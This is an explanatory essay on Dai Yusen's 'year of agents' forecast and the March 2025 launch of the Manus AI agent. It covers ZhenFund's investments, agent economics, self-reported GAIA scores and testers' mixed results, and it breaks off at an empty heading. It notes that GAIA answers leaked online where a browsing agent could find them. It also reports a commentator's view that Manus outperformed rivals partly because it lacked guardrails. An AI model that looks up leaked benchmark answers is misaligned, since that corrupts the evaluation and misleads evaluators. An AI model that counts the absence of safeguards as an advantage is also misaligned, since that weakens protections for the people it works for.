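# Dai Yusen's forecast that 2025 would be the year of AI agents, and the case of Manus

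## Dai Yusen, ZhenFund and the company behind Manus, up to the end of 2024

Dai Yusen is a Chinese technology investor and a managing partner of ZhenFund, a firm that backs companies at or near their founding. He forecast that general-purpose AI agents, systems that carry out many kinds of task from goal to result, would be the next phase of AI and would take off in 2025. In Chinese this idea is called Agent 元年, "the first year of agents". The forecast got an early and very public test in March 2025, when Butterfly Effect, a company in ZhenFund's portfolio, released an agent called Manus.

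Dai was a founder before he became an investor. According to ZhenFund, he dropped out of Stanford at 22 to start a business in China with a partner. Every venture capitalist they met turned them down except Bob Xu, later a co-founder of ZhenFund, who gave them $200,000. That project failed within six months, and they used their last 300,000 yuan to launch Jumei, an online retailer that reached 10 billion yuan in annual revenue. Jumei listed in New York in 2014 at a value of $4 billion, then lost about 90% of that value. According to an undated database entry, *Yusen Dai*, he was in charge of Jumei's product development, operations and online marketing. He joined ZhenFund in 2017.

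An early-stage investor buys a minority share of a company that may have little more than its founders, and no product yet. Most such companies fail, and the investor usually cannot sell the shares until another firm buys the business or it lists on a stock exchange, so nearly all the return comes from a handful of successes. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a fund pays $1 million for 10% of a start-up, later investors dilute the holding to 5%, and someone eventually buys the company for $2 billion. The fund receives $100 million, enough to cover ninety-nine other $1 million investments that failed completely. Venture firms mostly invest other people's money. They customarily charge around 2% of the fund each year and keep around 20% of the profit, which the partners share. ZhenFund has a managing director who raises money from outside investors, so its partners probably earn money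 in much the same way, with a modest income from fees and very large gains from the rare holding that becomes very valuable.

### Chatbots, workflows, agents and harnesses

Companies use the word "agent" loosely. In December 2025, Dai complained in a year-end episode of a Chinese technology podcast, What's Next|科技早知道's *年终总结2* (2025), that every AI company now seemed to be an agent company. The differences are easier to see in an ordinary task, such as planning five days in Kyoto in April for a family that wants to spend under $4,000.

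A chatbot only provides a written itinerary. The family itself then has to check whether the hotels have rooms, compare prices and make the bookings. If the first hotel is full, they have to go back and ask the chatbot again.

A workflow is a sequence of steps fixed by a programmer. To plan a trip, it might ask for the dates, query a flight database, take the cheapest result, query a hotel site, fill in a template and send it by email. A language model may handle one of the steps, such as writing the summary. The sequence runs the same way every time, which makes it cheap to run and predictable. But it breaks, or produces a useless plan, if a festival has filled every hotel in the city and the programmer wrote no step for that.

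An agent gets the goal and the budget and works out the steps itself. It looks up flights, finds Kyoto full and, without being told to, checks Osaka, a short train ride away. It then adds up the cost, finds that the total is over $4,000, and switches to a cheaper hotel before handing over the plan. Because the agent chooses its own steps, nobody can be sure beforehand what it will do, and a mistake at the second step can spoil everything that depends on it.

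Dai's own definition is close to this. He borrowed the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 2 the car helps but the driver must keep watching the road, and at level 3 the car takes over the driving under some conditions. He puts assistants at level 2 and agents at level 3. A person gives an agent a goal, and it plans a path, carries it out, reflects on whether it has done well and changes course if it has not. For him, the test is whether the person can stop paying attention, and many products sold as agents would fail it. However, he gave this definition at the end of 2025, after a year of watching agents at work.

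A language model cannot do any of this alone, because it only takes in text and produces more text. It needs software around it, which engineers call a harness. The harness sends the model the goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model replies with text that names a tool and what to do with it. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending. The same model can be a chatbot in one harness and an agent in another, so a company can build an agent without training its own model, as Butterfly Effect did.

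The loop also makes agents expensive to run, because the record grows with every step and the model has to process it again each time. *What Did Peak Ji Talk About Before Manus Was Acquired by Meta?* (2026), a listener's notes on an interview with Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, reports Ji as saying that agents use orders of magnitude more tokens (the small units of text by which model providers usually charge) than chatbots do.

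There is no sharp line between a workflow and an agent, since a developer can fix some steps and leave the others to the model. Ji wanted as few fixed steps as possible. In the launch video, quoted in Innovators Under 35's *Yichao “Peak” Ji* (2025), he said Manus was not "just another chatbot or workflow".

### From Peak Labs to the start of work on Manus

ZhenFund's connection with Ji long predates the current wave of AI. In high school, Ji wrote Mammoth, an iPhone web browser that earned him roughly $300,000. In 2012 he founded Peak Labs with money from ZhenFund and Sequoia Capital China, now called HongShan. Podsumo's *The Backstory I Didn’t Know*, a blogger's summary of the same interview, likens the arrangement to the American investor Peter Thiel's fellowship, which pays young people to leave college and start companies.

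Ji's next product was Magi, a search engine that extracted facts from web pages and arranged them in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. According to the listener's notes, the engineering was good but the business failed because Ji had underestimated how much the established search engines gained from their data. Early access to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shocked him. One general model, given instructions in plain language, could compete with the many pipelines that specialists had built for separate jobs. That experience may help explain why he bet on a general-purpose agent over a specialised one. Ji now describes specialisation as "adding constraints".

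Xiao Hong, the founder of Butterfly Effect, comes from Ji'an in Jiangxi province and studied at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan. According to the legal publisher Chambers, in around 2015 he founded Wuhan Nightingale Technology, which made software tools called Yiban and Weiban. ZhenFund was also an early investor in his previous venture, and did well enough from it to want to invest in him again. ChainCatcher's *Manus founder reveals financing information for the first time* (2025), a brief on Xiao's interview with Tencent's news service, reports that ZhenFund put everything it had earned from his last project into the new one.

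Xiao set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ZhenFund led the seed round, the first sale of shares to outside investors, in 2023. That year the company released Monica, an extension that adds an AI sidebar to a web browser. Monica can see the page that the user has open and passes the text to one of several commercial language models, which then translates it, summarises it or drafts a reply. It was meant to save people from copying and pasting between ChatGPT and whatever they were working on. By the definitions above, Monica was only an assistant, because the user still decided on every step. It sold mainly outside China. RAISE Summit's *Manus AI Founder, Tao Zhang*, a conference page for a talk by one of Xiao's co-founders, puts its users at 20 million.

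The team that would build Manus also came together in 2023. ChainCatcher credits the company's investors with helping to recruit Ji and Zhang Tao, who had led product work at Light Years Beyond, another AI start-up, and took the same role under Xiao. ZhenFund is the investor most likely to have introduced Ji, having funded him eleven years earlier, but ChainCatcher's brief does not name the investors who helped.

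Early in 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to buy the business for $30 million. ChinaTalk's *Manus* describes a plan to fold Monica's team and technology into Doubao, ByteDance's family of AI products. Xiao refused the offer, which was nearly three times what his company had raised from investors by the time Manus appeared.

Monica's revenue allowed the company to experiment. The team first tried to build a whole browser with AI inside it, an obvious next step for the makers of a browser extension, but the project failed. To save money and protect privacy, the browser ran small models on the user's own computer, but at around 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), they were too much worse than the best models in the cloud. The user and the AI also got in each other's way when both tried to control one machine. People could do short tasks faster themselves, and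 they had to leave the computer awake for long ones. People also rarely change browsers, as the makers of Arc, a well-liked alternative to Chrome, had already found.

Its replacement came from watching people use Cursor, an AI tool for programmers. Ji and his colleagues noticed that some of the users were not programmers. They talked to the AI about some other problem, and it solved the problem by writing code that they had no interest in reading. On this view, programming is a general way to get things done on a computer, and a product could hide it from the user. The browser could move to a computer in the cloud, so that the agent could work without tying up the user's own. Butterfly Effect began developing Manus on these lines in October 2024.

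A month later it closed its second round, known as a Series A. ChainCatcher lists the investors as Sequoia China, Tencent, ZhenFund and Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan. ChinaTalk dates the round to 2023, but zhangxinyue (2025), in *AI Agent Startup Manus Reports Nearly $100 Million Run Rate*, dates it to 2024, which fits the more specific date of November. The two rounds together raised just over $10 million, which is very little by the standards of companies that train their own models. Fortune (2025), comparing the two approaches, pointed out that training a single cutting-edge system can cost tens of millions of dollars. Xiao still owned 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025.

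### Dai's part in the investment, and what he stood to gain

On its team page, ZhenFund credits the first cheque to Manus to Liu Yuan, another managing partner, who joined the firm in 2014. The page lists Moonshot AI and Genspark among Dai's companies, but not Manus. ZhenFund first invested in Ji five years before Dai arrived. When the seed round closed, Butterfly Effect's business was a browser extension, and the firm was backing a founder who had already made ZhenFund money. The record therefore does not support the idea that Dai backed Manus because he foresaw agents.

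The confusion is understandable, because the host of What's Next|科技早知道 called Dai a very early investor in Manus, and Dai, like most partners in investment firms, speaks of "our" portfolio. As a managing partner, he may well have had a say in the decision. He also had an indirect tie to the second round through Wang Huiwen, one of the founders ZhenFund says he has backed. But ZhenFund says it has invested in more than 800 start-ups. A firm with that many holdings will own part of many successes whatever its partners predict, so its stake in Manus is poor evidence that Dai foresaw the rise of agents.

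Better evidence comes from a closed meeting on business opportunities in AI agents that ZhenFund held in Beijing on 9 March 2024, a year before the launch. According to ZhenFund's *ZhenCraft Review* (2024), more than 300 people applied within a week and just over fifty researchers and practitioners got in. Dai was one of four discussants, with his colleague Xie Yan, Hu Yichuan of the automation company Laiye and Tan Xu of Microsoft Research Asia. They discussed agent technology, its uses and the industry's prospects. The write-up contains none of Dai's remarks, so it cannot show that he already had 2025 in mind. But the meeting took place seven months before Butterfly Effect started on Manus, which lends some support to what Dai told the podcast in December 2025, that the rise of agents had not much surprised him because he and his colleagues had expected it early.

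Dai had a financial stake in the forecast. On the same podcast he named four of ZhenFund's better-known AI holdings: Kimi, the chatbot and model family made by Moonshot; Manus; Genspark, whose research tools are aimed at much the same professional users as Manus; and HeyGen, which generates video and depended least on the forecast. Because ZhenFund held both Manus and Genspark, it could benefit from the success of agents without having to choose between the two. If agents use far more tokens than chatbots, a shift to agents would also bring more business to model suppliers such as Moonshot.

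ZhenFund was still backing Manus after 2025. In October 2026 it joined a new round of more than $500 million for Butterfly Effect, according to the news portal 凤凰网's *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (2026). Dai would have profited from a successful Manus even if he had said nothing about 2025. But start-ups raise money more easily, and at higher valuations, when investors believe their time has come, and a well-known investor who announces the year of agents helps to spread that belief.

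## Why Dai expected agents to take off in 2025

There is no firm evidence that Dai made the forecast before Manus came out in March 2025. The clearest dated statement is from 14 December 2025, in *与 Koji 的 2026 开年对谈* (2025), an episode of ZhenFund's own podcast, 此话当真. According to a summary of the episode, products such as Manus had by then confirmed 2025 as the first year of agents. The speaker for ZhenFund was probably Dai, since the episode based its outlook for 2026 on three English words (return, research and remember), and Dai described the same scheme as his own on What's Next|科技早知道 later that month.

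Dai gives long interviews to Chinese podcasts, so an earlier recording may well exist. Without one, his remark that he had expected the rise of agents early on is a recollection by someone whose firm had invested in Manus. The reasons he gives also date from December 2025 or later, so some may be hindsight.

"Take off" could mean that agents become a leading kind of paid product, that they finish work reliably without supervision, or that most people use them. The first can happen without the other two, because a company can earn a lot from professionals who check everything the agent produces. Dai seems to have meant the first. The proof offered on ZhenFund's podcast was that products had arrived, and on What's Next he described Manus and Genspark as tools for "power users". By then he also openly doubted that agents were reliable enough to work unsupervised.

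### Other forecasts for 2025

Many others expected something similar. In an interview published by Sun (2024) on 9 December 2024, the Chinese model company 01.AI predicted that falling costs would bring an explosion of AI applications in 2025. According to Longport, its chief executive, Kai-Fu Lee, said much the same to the Chinese business outlet LatePost and expected many companies to fail commercially that year. AI applications include far more than agents, though. On 24 December, ChainCatcher's *AI Agent Annual Review and Outlook* (2024) called 2025 the start of a new era for agents specifically, but ChainCatcher covers cryptocurrency and is weak evidence of what AI developers thought.

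The heads of American laboratories went further than Dai. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three of their forecasts for 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected fully autonomous AIs to enter the workforce, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of software code by the end of the year, and Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than people. The list is second-hand and dates only Musk's forecast, to about April 2025. Altman's forecast is the closest to Dai's, but bolder, because a fully autonomous worker needs no supervision. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, thought reasoning would define 2025.

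Dai can't claim much credit for the date, but his reasons are more distinctive. When Manus launched, the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, in an article carried by NetEase, described agents as "poised for a breakout in 2025", as if its readers already knew. Such labels are also easy to apply to a new year. Lee (2026), in *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE*, called 2026 the "Year Zero" for companies that put several agents to work together.

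### Models that could manage many steps

Dai's argument starts with reasoning models. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. It had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to work through a problem at length before answering. Besides training a bigger model, developers could now improve an answer by giving the model more time to think. Dai told What's Next that he had seen o1 at the time as opening up this second option.

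This matters more for agents than for chatbots because errors compound. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36% of its jobs (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish about 82%. A model that seems only slightly better in conversation can therefore make an agent far more useful. Real agents do better than this calculation suggests because they can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but reasoning helps with that too.

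Better coding also helped because an agent that can program can write a short script to fetch a year of share prices and chart them, instead of clicking through a website page by page. According to Yopedia's summary of a 2026 interview, Dai regards coding as a general skill that makes AI better at office work, medicine and research.

Li Bojie, chief scientist of the agent start-up Pine AI, agreed with this part of the case. He discussed Manus on a live broadcast a week after its launch, which 01.me's *AI Agent, Destined to Explode* (2025) transcribes. He had long wanted to make an assistant like the one in the film *Her*, but said the models of the previous two years were too weak at complex tasks. He credited o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with changing that.

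Geopolitechs' *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups* describes a fair amount of doubt about whether o1 was as big an advance as its admirers believed. Wiblin (2026) recalls that o1 and its successor o3 led many people in early 2025 to expect transformative AI soon, and that the mood reversed in the second half of the year. Some of the confidence about agents in early 2025 was probably part of the same mood.

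Dai's account also leaves out common protocols, which Caixin Global (2025) credited, along with better models, for the spread of agents. These protocols are shared formats that let an agent connect to a calendar or a company database, for example, without a programmer building each connection separately. Li singled out Anthropic's Model Context Protocol.

Li thought that DeepSeek's open release of R1 in January 2025 had made good agents easier to develop, and it also made them cheaper to build. Dai had not expected this release. When o1 appeared, he worried that Chinese model companies would struggle to catch up because they had fewer chips and less data and money. He told What's Next that how quickly they caught up was his main surprise of 2025.

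### Attention, and the demand for tokens

*Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Dai reverses the title to say that for agents "attention is not all you need", using "attention" in its everyday sense. Video apps and social networks earn money from the time people spend looking at them, so their owners count daily users. Every app competes for the same limited waking hours. An agent works while its user does something else, and one person can run several at once. According to Yopedia, Dai would therefore measure progress by how long an agent can keep doing valuable work. Jiemian's article on the launch mentioned a similar measure, "Agentic Hours Per User", as a possible basis for Manus's business, so the idea was around by March 2025 even if Dai's own version came later.

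Hours are a poor measure if they mean the agent's own working time, because a slow agent would score better than a fast one. A better measure is how long the job would take a competent person, and how much of that time the agent saves them. As a made-up example, suppose a report takes three hours to write by hand. The user spends 10 minutes explaining the job to the agent and an hour checking the result. One report in five is so bad that the user has to write it from scratch, which adds an average of 36 minutes. The agent then saves 74 minutes of the three hours, or only 14 if checking takes two hours. The attention argument therefore depends heavily on reliability, which Dai left out of his slogan.

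Dai told What's Next that when he considers an investment, he has a tool such as Manus prepare the rough industry study that an analyst would once have written, and then he looks it over. That is worth paying for, but it still takes his attention. He also described a second group of AI products that make money by taking up attention, such as the comic-style dramas that Chinese companies generate from online novels. Their viewers don't much mind mistakes. So even by Dai's account, agents were only one way for AI products to grow.

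Longer tasks require more computing because the model processes more tokens, a claim for which Ji Yichao, not Dai, is the clearest source. In a hypothetical 50-step task where each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record that the model rereads, it would process 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 50,000 at the last. The total would be 1,275,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for a single chat reply. Providers can store and reuse some of this work, so the cost grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

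It is less certain that total spending will rise, because prices are falling too. Sun reported 01.AI's estimate that the industry's cost of running models falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, an agent's job that takes a hundred times as many tokens as a chat would, after two years, cost what the chat originally did. Li expected prices to fall further. His "bold theory" was that chip makers and model companies each charge about ten times their costs, so a company making both could do a $2 Manus task for two cents. He admitted that much of the markup pays for research, so two cents looks far too low as a full cost. Still, demand for computing will keep growing only if people give agents many more jobs as the price falls.

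Dai had become more careful about this by 2026. According to Yopedia, he distinguished between the tokens a company buys, the software they produce and any resulting profit, and he thought nobody had yet proved that the software leads to profit. Many companies that used huge numbers of tokens in March 2026 had already cut back by the time he spoke. The sellers of agents may not gain much either. McGrew expects the supply of agents to be almost unlimited, which would push the price of their work down towards the cost of the computing, and most of the money would then go to the companies that supply it.

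### Being first with a new ability

此话当真 argues that founders should bet on what the technology will support in six to twelve months. If they wait until a model can clearly do the job, larger companies will be building the same product. If they start too early, they run out of money or patience before the technology is ready. Butterfly Effect started its AI browser too early, relying on small models that were not good enough. Its timing was better with Manus, which it began in October 2024. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out before the launch five months later.

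Dai cites Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, and Midjourney, an image generator, as small companies that turned a new ability into a product. Cursor shows that the rewards can be large. Benedict Evans (2025) noted on 9 March that its maker, Anysphere, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $10 billion, up from $2.5 billion in January. But Microsoft, a far larger company, had released a similar tool, GitHub Copilot, before Cursor came out, and Dai compared the two to argue that Cursor was the better product. Midjourney trains its own models, so it is a weak precedent for a company that pays to use other companies' models. Both examples were also chosen after they had succeeded, and a fair test would count the start-ups that made the same bet and failed.

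Keeping a lead is the harder problem. Evans cited Manus as a sign that companies in this business have no real "moats", or advantages that competitors can't easily copy. A speaker from Manus came close to agreeing in a talk published by Data Phoenix. Someone at a leading laboratory had said Manus was six months ahead of other agents, but the speaker put the lead at three months and said working fast was a start-up's only protection. Three months is not long when customers can cancel a subscription at any time, but it may be enough for an early investor if a larger company buys the start-up before the lead disappears.

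### General or specialised

Dai advises founders to build general products while a technology is young. A specialised product often contains a lot of work to make up for the current model's weaknesses. A team might spend a year writing rules to help a model read contracts, only for the next model to read them well without the rules. A general agent can switch to the new model and improve at everything. Dai compares the harness to a computer's operating system and the model to its processor, which the owner can replace. He also thinks that users who have spent time setting up a harness are reluctant to leave it, and that their work in it produces data that can improve the product.

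Li disagreed about where start-ups' opportunities lay. In March 2025 he said they were mainly in specialised fields, where start-ups could build up professional data and industry knowledge. He expected device and operating-system makers to compete over general agents. Start-ups could also use reinforcement learning to train a model on an industry's experience, and Li thought a small model trained this way could beat a large one within its field.

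Li admired Manus's principle of "Less Structure, More Intelligence", the idea that a model can achieve more when people impose fewer rules on it. He expected everyone to have a general assistant eventually, and he was not arguing that specialised agents are cleverer. He disagrees with Dai mainly about who will own that assistant. Dai's list of successful harnesses gives Li some support, because it includes Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A start-up with a general agent may have to compete with the companies whose models it buys. But Li expected large companies to be cautious about releasing general agents, which would give a fast start-up some time.

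Dai and Li also disagree about how much improved models will solve. Dai's advice works best if the next model will have most of the knowledge a job requires. In September 2025 Li's site, 01.me (2025), compared the best models to top graduates in their first job, who know a lot but have no experience. It argued that agents started every task from scratch, and that a better model would still lack knowledge of how a particular business works, because that knowledge is private and keeps changing. This seems right for work such as handling one insurer's claims. It matters much less for researching a market or making slides, where most of the material is public or the user can supply it. Dai's case for general agents is strongest for such jobs, which Manus and Genspark were selling agents to do.

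Dai also thinks these jobs suit Chinese founders. He told What's Next that office workers in China, Japan, the United States and Brazil want much the same things from a tool like Manus, so a Chinese team can sell to the whole world from the start. Politics and unfamiliarity with the market make it harder for Chinese teams to sell to large American companies, but individual professionals can sign up online, and Chinese companies learned how to reach such customers abroad with apps like TikTok. This part of his thinking may be older than the rest, since ZhenFund's *ZhenCraft* (2024) records a meeting in Shenzhen on 7 December 2024 about how Chinese start-ups could build world-class AI products.

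Some evidence for this soon appeared. Osawa and Yang reported in *OpenAI, Investors Eye Agent Startups Led by Chinese Founders* that Chinese founders following Manus into the American market had caught the attention of OpenAI and others. KrASIA's *Chinese AI agents made a splash in 2025* quotes an AI professional in Silicon Valley who said that American companies were "stunned" by Genspark. Dai concluded that Manus was no fluke. He expected more such companies to follow as long as the wider environment did not change fundamentally, which was a large condition for a Chinese company selling AI to Americans.

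## The launch of Manus in March 2025 and the dispute over what it could do

On 5 March 2025, Butterfly Effect posted an English-language video of Manus on several social networks. Within a day, the Chinese business outlet Yicai published *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research* (Liu, 2025), which reported the company's boldest claim, that Manus outperformed Deep Research. OpenAI had released Deep Research, an agent that searched the web and wrote long reports, a month earlier. Ji Yichao said Manus was "truly autonomous".

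Few people could check what Manus could do, because using it required an invitation code. ChinaTalk passed on reports that resellers were asking 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $14,000) for a code, though it was unclear whether anyone had paid that much. According to Innovators Under 35, the waiting list reached around 2 million people within a week. That figure measures curiosity, since joining was free and most of those people had only seen the video.

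Dean Ball, an American policy writer, wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the codes seemed to go mainly to well-known influencers. Shawn Wang, who runs a podcast and a conference for AI engineers, told ChinaTalk that this made him somewhat suspicious, since earlier agents had been launched with similarly breathless posts. But the company also had a practical reason to ration access. An investor told Jiemian, in the article carried by NetEase, that Manus would have to manage user numbers carefully or its servers would overload and its reputation would suffer.

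### How Manus screened résumés

In one part of the video, Ji sends Manus a zip file of résumés and asks for help choosing between the candidates. Manus first writes a task list: unpack the file, read each résumé, note what matters, compare the candidates and rank them. The user can watch it tick off the items. When a tester at United Nations University later asked Manus for a critical report on Meta's Llama 4 models, the list changed as Manus searched, and the report was ready about 15 minutes later.

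According to the research firm Sacra, Manus runs each task on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre, equipped with a browser, code tools and office software. *From Mind to Machine* (2025), an academic paper on Manus, describes the machine as a Linux sandbox, walled off so that a mistake there can't damage anything else. To open the zip file, the model writes a command to unpack it. The harness runs the command on the virtual machine and sends the list of files back to the model.

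Manus then opens the résumés one at a time and saves notes on each to a file, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in a very long record. The notes let Manus compare the candidates without rereading every page. If needed, it can use the browser to look up what a candidate's former employer does. It can also write a short program to turn the notes into a spreadsheet. The user gets a ranking and the files behind it, and can close the laptop while Manus works because nothing is running on it.

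This is an agent by the definition used so far, since nobody programmed those steps specifically for résumés. But the video can't show whether Manus is a good recruiter. There is no correct ranking of the candidates to compare its ranking with, and a viewer who hasn't read the résumés can't tell a careful ranking from one that merely looks plausible.

On 10 March, Ji confirmed on X that Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and on fine-tuned versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. Fine-tuning is extra training on examples of a particular kind of work. Fortune noted that it was unclear how much the company had built on top of these models, and that the company had published no detailed paper, code or model weights.

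Jiemian reported an estimated cost of $2 per task, which some people it spoke to thought unsustainable. The figure is plausible. Anthropic then charged $3 per million tokens for text that its mid-sized Claude models read, and about a tenth of that for text they had recently processed. The hypothetical 50-step task in the previous section, with its 1,275,000 tokens of reading, would therefore cost about $3.80 at full price, or about 40 cents if nearly all of the reading qualified for the discount. Writing costs more per token, and the virtual machine adds to the cost. At $2 per task, a subscriber on the $19 monthly plan that Sacra lists would use up the fee during the tenth task.

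### The GAIA scores

The claim that Manus had beaten OpenAI rested on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. *Benchmark*, a page from Princeton HAL, a university project that tests agents, divides the questions into three levels. Level 1 typically needs one tool or a short chain of reasoning, level 2 needs several tools together, and level 3 needs a long plan with many intermediate actions. Each question has a single correct answer, which the agent's answer must match exactly.

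eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI’s?* makes clear that the Manus team ran the test on its own product. The figures for Deep Research came from OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), which also gives a set of scores that Manus left out of its chart.

| Level | Manus, one attempt | Deep Research, one attempt | Deep Research, most common of 64 answers | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
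| 1 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 78.7% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 73.2% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 58.0% | 42.3% |

Manus scored higher at every level when each system had one attempt per question, which is a fair comparison. When OpenAI ran Deep Research 64 times on each question and took the most common answer, Deep Research scored higher than Manus at level 2 and very slightly higher at level 3. Running a question 64 times takes far more computation, so this result matters little for judging Manus as a product, but it suggests that the two systems were close in ability on the harder questions.

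The samples were also small. Manus's level 3 score of 57.7% equals 15 out of 26, and GAIA's public practice set has 26 questions at that level, so Manus was probably tested on that set. If so, its ten-point lead at level 3 amounts to two or three questions, and its lead at level 2 to about one. Only its level 1 lead, about six questions, looks like more than chance.

Leaked answers are a more serious problem. OpenAI found that the answers to GAIA were widely available online and blocked several websites so that its agent could not look them up. The two notes about the test on Manus's website state that Manus ran in its standard mode and that the rival figures came from OpenAI. Neither mentions blocking websites. Manus may have taken the same precaution, or may never have come across the answers. But an agent with a web browser could find them by accident, and nobody could rule that out without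 an outside test. More than a year later, Steel.dev's leaderboard still marked Manus's result as self-reported.

Even a clean GAIA score would leave out much of what a customer pays for. It doesn't reflect how well a report is argued, how long it took or how much it cost, and the questions don't require an agent to spend money. The questions are also more precise than many real requests. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* describes a successor that separately tests how agents handle ambiguous instructions and changing circumstances. Manus's scores are decent evidence that it could look things up about as well as the best agent of the time, but much weaker evidence that it could do a job unsupervised.

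### What people found when they tried it

Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch asked Manus to order a fried chicken sandwich from a well-rated restaurant that would deliver to him. The first attempt crashed after about ten minutes, and on the second Manus found a sandwich but could not complete the order. When he asked it to book a flight from New York to Japan, it returned links to airline and travel sites, some of them broken. It also failed to reserve a restaurant table, and it worked on a fighting game for half an hour, then stopped without finishing. A spokesperson replied that the closed test was meant to stress the system and find its problems.

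Ball, however, told ChinaTalk that Manus succeeded on its first attempt at a similar task, booking a train ticket on Amtrak's website. This was his usual test for such agents, and Operator, OpenAI's agent for controlling a browser, had consistently failed it. Wang said members of his podcast's community had run the two side by side and Manus consistently won. Ball called Manus the best general-purpose agent of its kind he had tried, though still glitchy and unpredictable. He had used it for only a couple of prompts, on a borrowed account.

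These reports can be reconciled. An agent that completes half of its bookings can succeed for one tester and fail for another, and none of these testers ran enough trials to estimate a success rate. Ball was also comparing Manus with Operator, while Wiggers was asking whether it could do the job. Manus could easily have been the best agent available for making bookings and still have been too unreliable to depend on.

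Manus did better at research and building things, where a partly successful result is still useful. Derya Unutmaz, a cancer immunotherapy researcher, told Fortune that the quality was great, though Manus took longer than Deep Research. Ashutosh Shrivastava, a developer in Bangalore, used it to build a website and a game. Other users complained of crashes, slowness and factual errors. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University who had tried it, called it "a half-finished product" and suspected the company wanted to be first in order to attract investors.

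The endorsements that Manus later put on its website fit this pattern, although the company chose them. A public health professor asked for a dashboard of sustainability figures and got one that did not work, but she could give it to her web developer as a mock-up. A civil rights lawyer was "blown away" by a 721-page research tool on First Amendment law. He did not mention checking its legal claims, which could take more time than most people would expect the tool to save.

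The spokesperson's reply is a fair answer to the crashes, which Fortune blamed on limited computing power and which more servers could fix, but not to the factual errors. It is also hard to reconcile with the launch, when the company called its agent "truly autonomous" a week before describing it as an early test version.

### Did Manus have any technology of its own?

After Ji named the models, many people called Manus a wrapper, a dismissive word for a product built on other companies' models. Some of them meant that Butterfly Effect had invented nothing. One early tester told Jiemian that there was little new in the technology, but praised the way the team had put it together as flawless. On the evening of the launch, another team released an open-source imitation, OpenManus, according to a developer's analysis on Alibaba Cloud's community site. The developer then built a simple version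 himself, based on OpenManus, his own use of Manus, and what people online said were Manus's instructions to the model.

But copying a product's outline is much easier than matching its quality, and the parts had been available to everyone for months. Anthropic offered a version of Claude that could operate a computer, but only to developers, who had to write software around it. Google's Mariner, an agent inside the Chrome browser, was still a research project, and Operator was open only to OpenAI's subscribers. Rohit Krishnan, another guest on ChinaTalk, asked why no American start-up had built Manus six months earlier. He answered that founders expected the big laboratories to crush them, while the laboratories cared more about smarter models than about products. Wang added that, after earlier failures, most people building agents had found it safer to give their agents less autonomy.

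Ball thought Manus had no guardrails, and that this was probably part of why it outperformed Operator and Anthropic's agent, whose makers had reputations to protect and staff who would object. He had not looked through the company's website thoroughly, but Krishnan had searched for any remark by Xiao Hong about safety and found none. Krishnan was glad that somebody had gone ahead, and regarded the risks of agents this weak as ordinary engineering problems. If Ball was right, Manus's apparent engineering lead came partly from its maker's greater willingness to let the agent act, which a larger company could match by changing its policy.

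The fairest test would have been to run Manus against another harness using the same version of Claude. The company's chart compared Manus only with Deep Research and the previous best score, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the harness and how much from the model. Still, the claim that Manus was just Claude seems wrong. A model alone cannot unpack a zip file or keep notes, and someone had to make the model and its tools work together well enough for strangers to use. Manus had its own engineering, though a competitor could have reproduced most of it.

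### Would the model makers absorb it?

Other critics thought Manus might not last even if its engineering was excellent. Ball said that if he had invested in Manus, he would worry that the big laboratories' next generation of agents might "steamroll" it, a word he borrowed from Sam Altman. Wang also saw a danger that laboratories would stop selling their best models to companies like Manus. He predicted that OpenAI would never offer its o3 model to outside developers, but OpenAI did so the following month.

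When OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025, the month before Manus launched, it expected to combine that agent's research with Operator's ability to act on websites, so that ChatGPT could carry out longer jobs by itself. On 17 July it released the combination as ChatGPT agent, which users could select from a menu inside ChatGPT. The blog essay *Manus Who Fled Abroad Wants a Good Price*, whose subtitle announced the death of general agents, describes how the agent, asked to plan for a wedding, took 25 minutes to compare hotel prices in a browser, make a travel guide with maps and recommend outfits. Manus was selling a very similar service.

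As the critics predicted, a model maker built the same product, and OpenAI did so in only four and a half months. If they also expected this to put Manus out of business quickly, they were wrong, because its annualised revenue had reached about $100 million by December 2025. Demand for agents was probably growing fast enough to support several companies, and paying customers who liked Manus had no urgent reason to leave.

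However, those five months showed only that a start-up could survive alongside a model maker for a while, not that Manus's position was secure. OpenAI could offer its agent to people who already paid for ChatGPT and did not have to buy its model from a competitor, while Manus had to win each customer separately and pay Anthropic for much of the work. ChatGPT agent might also have been a poor first attempt, in which case Manus had beaten one product and could still lose to the next.

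### Dai's operating-system reply

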